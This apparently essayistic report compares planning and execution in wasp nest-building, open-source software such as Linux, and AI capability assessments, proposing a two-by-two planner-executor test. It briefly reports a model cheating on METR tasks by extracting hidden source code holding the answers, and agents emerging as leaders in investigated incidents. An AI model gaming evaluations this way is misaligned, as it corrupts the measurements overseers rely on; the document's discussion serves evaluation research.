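The nest acts as a shared record of the work, but insects that rely on it can be bad at correcting mistakes. In 1978 Smith tested a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with each finished stage prompting the next. When Smith made a hole in the neck of a partly built funnel, the wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole. A hole is the cue for starting a funnel, and the wasp evidently couldn't tell that this one only needed a patch.

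A good set of rules is also hard to find. In a more general simulation by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, the artificial wasps responded to 20 neighbouring positions, each of which was empty or held one of two types of brick, giving 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible arrangements. Between 12 and 39 rules were enough to build structures resembling the nests of several real species, but there are more than 10^100 ways to choose 13 arrangements for the wasps to respond to.

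The real insects' rules evolved over millions of years, as colonies with bad rules died out. The wasps therefore didn't have to work out their own rules, and neither did the language model in MAKER, which made over a million moves by following a strategy that people had put in its prompt. Both are good evidence that executors can manage without an overall plan once they have the right rule. But natural selection is too slow to produce a new rule for a project that needs one.

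### Raymond's bazaar

Open-source software is a closer comparison, because people write it to do particular jobs. Anyone may read, copy and change the code of an open-source program, and many contributors are volunteers. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) recalls believing that large programs had to be built like cathedrals, by an expert or a small group working in isolation. He changed his mind because of Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991. Thousands of people were developing it over the internet, which reminded Raymond of a noisy bazaar.

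Raymond tested the approach on fetchmail, a program for collecting email. He nearly always released a new version at least every ten days, and sometimes every day, to a group of testers that grew to almost 300. They found problems quickly and often sent fixes. He summed up the advantage as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

The most valuable design idea also came from a user, who sent Raymond code for handing incoming mail to the computer's ordinary mail system. Raymond realised almost at once that this would make most of fetchmail's other ways of delivering mail unnecessary, and he later removed them. Knowing the whole program helped him. He had taken over an older program, popclient, and rewrote it partly to understand it completely.

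This experience fits the conditions Raymond set for the bazaar style. He thought starting a project this way would be very hard, because contributors need something they can run and test. The coordinator must be able to recognise other people's good designs but doesn't have to invent brilliant ones. Torvalds had based Linux on the design of Unix, an older operating system, just as Raymond had started from popclient.

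Netscape's 1998 release of its browser's source code didn't meet the first condition, because for more than a year outsiders couldn't build the program without a licence for a commercial software library. The project, later called Mozilla, attracted much less outside help than its founders had hoped.

Raymond's example of a lasting open project is the text editor Emacs, which kept a consistent design for 15 years while hundreds of contributors came and went. But he adds that only its author was active the whole time. Torvalds has likewise stayed with Linux since 1991. These two projects therefore fit the claim that a long project needs a long-term planner at least as well as the claim that it doesn't.

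A project that changes coordinators is a better test of whether the same coordinator has to stay throughout. In 1997 a group of developers copied the code of the compiler GCC and developed it openly under the name EGCS, while a closed group continued with the original. Within months EGCS had better features, and in 1999 GCC's sponsor put the EGCS team in charge of GCC. Raymond considers this close to a controlled experiment on openness. The case also suggests that new coordinators can take over a large program and improve it, although both projects drew on the same pool of developers, so the new coordinators may already have known the code well.

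### Linux's hierarchy

Linux today has more structure than the word "bazaar" suggests. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, Torvalds is the only person who can add changes to the main version of the kernel. But he can't inspect them all. Of the more than 9,500 changes in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 himself.

The Linux kernel has separate subsystems for networking, memory, video devices and so on, and most have a maintainer who decides which changes to accept. Maintainers collect changes from contributors or from more specialised maintainers, then ask Torvalds to add them. He looks closely at some but generally trusts the maintainers. This chain rarely has more than two or three links.

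These maintainers select work more than they assign it. The documentation advises newcomers to look for bugs, especially things that used to work and no longer do. Kernel developers can find plenty of tasks by looking for what is broken, as did the agents that wrote Anthropic's compiler without a leader, so nobody has to draw up a list of the roughly 13,000 changes that go into a typical version.

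Selecting changes still requires understanding how they fit together. If one developer changes a central function while others are writing code that uses its old form, each change might work when tested alone, but the combination won't. To find such conflicts early, one developer combines the subsystems' pending changes in a trial version called linux-next. So although Linux has no overall plan, it does have people responsible for integration and maintainers who understand each subsystem as a whole.

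### Whether code mirrors its organisation

A crowd of contributors can work on a program only if each can change a small part without learning the rest, which depends on how the program is divided. Conway argued in 1968 that organisations produce designs that copy their communication patterns. If so, the parts of a program should be more independent when scattered volunteers write it than when a team in one office does.

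In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested this "mirroring hypothesis" on pairs of similar programs. One program in each pair came from an open-source project with scattered contributors, and the other from a small, close-knit team. They measured each program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files.

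For example, suppose the billing system had only three files, and the bills file used the charges file, which used the meter file. A change to the meter file could affect all three, a change to the charges file could affect two, and a change to the bills file could affect only that file. The average is two files out of three, so the propagation cost is 67%.

| Type of program | Open-source project | Close-knit team |
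|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, similar in size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair. In some pairs, both programs had about as many direct links between files, but the other program had longer chains of indirect links. Programmers find such chains hard to see. The commercial managers that MacCormack and colleagues worked with nearly always thought their designs were highly modular.

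Gnumeric has by far the highest figure among the open-source programs, and its team was unusually concentrated. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%. The mirroring hypothesis would predict this, but the design may also have shaped the team, because contributors would have had to understand much more of Gnumeric before they could safely change it. The number of people contributing in a year fell from over 50 to between 10 and 15.

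The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. Volunteers may write more independent parts because they rarely talk to one another. Or they may join projects whose parts are already independent, so that projects with tangled designs never attract many volunteers. MacCormack and colleagues think both processes probably occur. They studied only large, successful open-source projects, so their data can't show how many projects with tangled designs failed. Their sample is also small, and they matched programs by type and size without checking that each pair did the same things.

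If volunteers choose projects that are already well divided, then somebody divided the work before they joined. That may not have taken long. The first version of Linux had only 45 files, and MacCormack and colleagues consider Torvalds's design choices at that stage critical to its early success. Developers can also change the division later. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* describes an effort to redesign Mozilla so that its parts would be more independent.

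So the crowd didn't need a planner to hand out its tasks, but it did need a good initial division. Many people start open-source projects, and contributors can ignore the badly designed ones. With enough projects to choose from, no single founder needs to be especially good at dividing up a program. The water company can't rely on this kind of selection because it has only one billing project.

### One product by a fixed date

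Markets, insect colonies and open-source projects manage without a central planner under similar conditions. The way their parts fit together is stable. Wasps' cells always have six sides, and the design of Unix was about 20 years old when Torvalds borrowed it. Failure also does little harm to the system as a whole, though it often hurts whoever fails. A rejected change to Linux may waste a month of its author's time, but the kernel still works. Finally, selection has had time to remove what doesn't work.

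The main objection to using markets, insect colonies and open-source projects as models is that none of them has to deliver one specified product by a fixed date. Nobody tells the market how much tin to produce. The position of termites' pillars depends on where the first pellets happened to fall. Linux keeps to a rough timetable, with a new version every two or three months, but a feature that isn't ready has to wait for a later version. Most versions also come out with a few known faults.

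According to Raymond, a project can either fix the date and drop whatever isn't finished, or fix the list of features and release the program when they are all ready. He thinks holding programmers to both ruins the quality. The water company wants both, because it has to send correct bills from the day it switches off the old system.

A planner doesn't guarantee success either, as NASA's cost overruns show. But a planner can at least move people from less important work to whatever is holding up the launch. Torvalds, by contrast, can reject a volunteer's change but can't order the volunteer to write a different one.

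The company could try to copy selection by paying for several attempts. If ten teams each had an independent 20% chance of building a working system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With human engineers, that would mean paying for ten years of work to get one system. AI agents might make the extra attempts cheap enough to be worthwhile.

But the teams' chances wouldn't be independent if they all received the same instructions, since all ten might decide to keep only monthly totals. The company also couldn't tell which system was best until prices rose mid-month, and paying for more teams wouldn't make that happen sooner. A test with an invented price rise would expose the problem in the first week, but somebody would have to think of including one.

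## Planner and executor ability in AI risk assessments

An AI risk assessment can expose only the problems that its designers thought to test for. AI companies and outside evaluators want to know whether a system could do AI research, or carry out a long and dangerous project, with little human help. If planning and execution are separate abilities, the answer may depend on which model does which job, but most current assessments give one score for both.

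### What current assessments measure

The best-known score is METR's task horizon. At a 50% success rate, METR estimates a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart four months later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks in METR's established suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers horizons above that length unreliable.

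Cheating makes the figures harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating from it than from any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

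METR also uses tasks that depend more on judgement. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 includes METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1. The model performed below expert level at open-ended research and at assessing conceptual arguments. It did much better in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its progress. METR expects real AI research to depend more on foresight and on finding ways to get feedback than such contests do. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found the newer Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

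Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for AI research, which covers two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the other, AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition, mainly because staff who used the model every day didn't find it close to replacing them. They saw it state guesses as facts and repeatedly try actions that weren't working. The assessment counts both faults equally against the model, although repeating a failed action is a planning fault and a wrong guess can spoil the execution of a good plan.

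Anthropic also runs a test called CoBench. It gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have likewise defined thresholds by results. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the "High" level for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year included a level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Neither definition specifies whether one agent or many would do the work, or who would plan it.

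| Assessment | System tested | Who divides the task | Separate score for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task horizons | One model in a harness | The model, within a task METR has defined | No |
| METR's judgement tasks | One model | The model, within a task METR has defined | Only for research judgement |
| CoBench | One model | The model, within a problem Anthropic has chosen | No |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Its models and staff in everyday use | Staff and models | No |

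Anthropic does test teams of agents on ProgramBench, but it reports the results under general capabilities and doesn't cite them as a reason for judging that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the research threshold.

### How one score can mislead

Suppose that a project succeeds only if the plan is workable and the executor makes no fatal mistake, and that these two conditions are independent. Model A plans well but makes many mistakes in execution, while Model B plans badly but executes well.

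| System | Workable plan | Successful execution | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Model B alone | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| A plans, B executes | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Tester plans, B executes | 100% | 90% | 90% |

If A plans and B executes, they will succeed about four times out of five, even though each model alone fails more than nine times out of ten. An assessor who tested the models only separately might conclude that neither is any use for the project.

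An assessor who writes the plan for Model B makes the opposite mistake. The 90% is a fair measure of B's execution, but the assessor is crediting B with planning it didn't do. The small model in MAKER, which followed a strategy that people supplied, would score very well on such a test.

In Anthropic's tests for biological risk, a good result reflects both the model and the expert using it. In one exercise, biologists worked with experts in using language models to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of general biologists from that of plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. But in Anthropic's other tests, the model built on whatever framing users gave it, so it gave weak answers to weak questions.

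Failures are just as ambiguous. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. That result alone doesn't show whether the models needed a better plan or more careful execution.

### A two-by-two test

An assessor could separate the two abilities by testing a strong model and a weak one in both roles. The planner would write the subtasks, read the executor's reports and revise the plan. The executor would see only its current subtask. All four combinations would get the same tasks, harness and budget. Cao and Liu came close by changing the model in one role at a time, but they never paired the same strong third model with a weak planner in one run and a weak executor in another. Cursor's database test had no run with a weak planner and strong workers.

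The table gives three sets of invented results. Each effect is in percentage points.

| | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong | Planner effect | Executor effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both abilities needed | 8% | 32% | 18% | 72% | 39 | 25 | +30 |
| Either ability enough | 8% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 32 | 32 | −40 |
| Mostly execution | 8% | 10% | 70% | 72% | 2 | 62 | 0 |

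An assessor who tested each model only by itself would get the same scores in every row, 8% for the weak model and 72% for the strong one. The rows differ only in the scores of the mixed teams.

In the top row, replacing the weak planner with the strong one adds 24 points when the executor is weak and 54 when the executor is strong. The planner's main effect is the average of these gains, 39. Replacing the weak executor with the strong one adds 10 points when the planner is weak and 40 when the planner is strong, so the executor's main effect is 25. The interaction is the difference between the planner's two gains, 54 − 24 = 30.

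A positive interaction can occur even when a strong planner and a strong executor don't work unusually well together. In the top row, the better planner quadruples the success rate with either executor, from 8% to 32% and from 18% to 72%. This is the expected result if success simply requires both a workable plan and good execution. Only a success rate above 72% for the strong pair would be evidence that they work unusually well together.

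A negative interaction suggests that strength in one role can make up for weakness in the other. A strong executor might correct instructions that make no sense, or a strong planner might write instructions detailed enough for a weak executor to follow. The planner hardly matters in the bottom row, so the planner argument would be wrong about those tasks.

A large planner effect would support the claim that dividing work takes skill, but it wouldn't show that the skill requires a long task horizon. To check that, the assessor would need a planner that has a short horizon but does well on a separate test of planning. If that planner did as well as the strong model, the claim that the planner needs a long horizon would be false for those tasks.

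### Adding a human plan and an outside record

A human-written plan would show how much better the planning could be. Suppose an experienced engineer's plan is workable 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong model's plan in the top row. The weak executor would then succeed 36% of the time with the engineer's plan and 32% with the model's, while the strong executor would succeed 81% and 72% of the time. The model's planning would be close to the human standard. If the engineer's plan instead doubled the success rate, planning would be the main weakness.

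The engineer should be able to revise the plan as often as the AI planner can. Otherwise the comparison would mix the quality of the first plan with the benefit of replanning. Several engineers should take part, because people differ too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a precedent for keeping the human side constant. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of their own working time to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours.

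In another set of runs, researchers could give every team a searchable record of its decisions, test results and dependencies, stored outside the models' context windows. If this raised the success rate of the weak planner with a strong executor from 18% to 60%, most of the planner's weakness would have been in keeping track of the project. If the record made little difference, the planner more likely lacks foresight or skill in dividing the work. The agents or the software should write the record, because researchers who listed the dependencies would be doing part of the planning.

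### Cost, task length and contamination

The full design has ten conditions: four teams without a record, the same four with one, and two executors with a human plan. If each run cost as much as the cheapest of Cursor's database runs, $1,339, then 50 tasks in each condition would cost about $670,000. The four teams without a record would account for about $268,000 of that. If writing a plan takes 5% of the time needed for a one-month task, an engineer would spend about eight hours on each plan, or roughly 400 hours on 50 plans.

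Fewer tasks would leave the results too uncertain. If each team attempts *n* tasks and the results are independent, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is

1.96 × √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where the sum covers the four success rates *p*. For the top row with 50 tasks, this gives ±22 points around an interaction of 30, and half as much, ±11, around the planner effect of 39. Fifty tasks are therefore enough to detect a large planner effect but give only a rough idea of the interaction.

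Giving every team the same tasks should reduce the uncertainty, because much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Among METR's tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third.

The tasks have to be too long for the strong model to finish easily by itself, or the planner will have nothing useful to add. They should also come in several lengths, such as 4, 16 and 64 hours, because the planner effect should grow with length if the planner argument is right. Some tasks should include a late surprise, like the price rise on the 15th.

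A planner may have memorized the design of a familiar project such as SQLite during training, which would make it look better at planning than it is. Unpublished projects avoid this problem, and a company could find them in its own past work, as Anthropic did for CoBench. Assessors would also have to check both the planner and the executor for cheating, because even a useless plan will appear to have worked if the executor finds the hidden answers.

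### When low risk depends on limited ability

The difference between planning and executing ability matters most when an assessment treats a model's weakness as a reason to think the risk is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims that their developers didn't intend. In October, their best guess was that the claim was right as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

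If an assessment rates risk as low because the models' capability is limited, a test that underestimates capability undermines that conclusion. METR's evaluations suggest that judgement and foresight are among the main things the models lack. A better planner might supply both.

The relevant planner depends on the threat. A person who wants to misuse a model can write the plan, so the human-plan condition is the most relevant one for misuse. Misaligned agents would not have that person's help, but they might work with other models in the same company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this kind of setting by looking at agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some agents became leaders in the OpenAI incidents that METR investigated in August. So a group of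 agents may produce a planner even if nobody appoints one.

The same problem affects assessments of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily examine why. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

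### The case for a single measure

An end-to-end score has the advantage of measuring the result people care about. A planner scored on its own could get high marks for plans that no executor can follow. Cao and Liu kept final success as their measure because the accuracy of one component doesn't show how its mistakes affect what comes later.

Using separate models for planning and execution can also change the ability the assessor is trying to measure. A model working alone may revise its plan halfway through writing a function because of something it has just found. When another model does the planning, the executor has to report the discovery before the plan can change, and may not identify it as important. The pair can therefore fail because of poor communication even if one model plans well and the other executes well.

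A single score for each model also takes less work to keep up to date. Ten models can form 100 planner-executor pairs, counting those in which one model does both jobs. Adding an eleventh model creates 21 more pairs to test, but requires only one more single-model test.

The single score also shows trends well, though its exact level is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, equal jumps on the chart aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

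Anthropic's acceleration condition is also an end-to-end measure, applied to the whole company. If staff found a very effective combination of planner and executor, it would eventually show up as faster progress. But Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag, and the indicators can't detect what outsiders achieve by combining models from different companies.

These are good reasons to keep an end-to-end score, but they don't require the system under test to be a single model. Assessors could report one score for the model alone and another for the best team they can build around it, including other developers' models. They would need the two-by-two test only occasionally, to find out which role in that team to strengthen.
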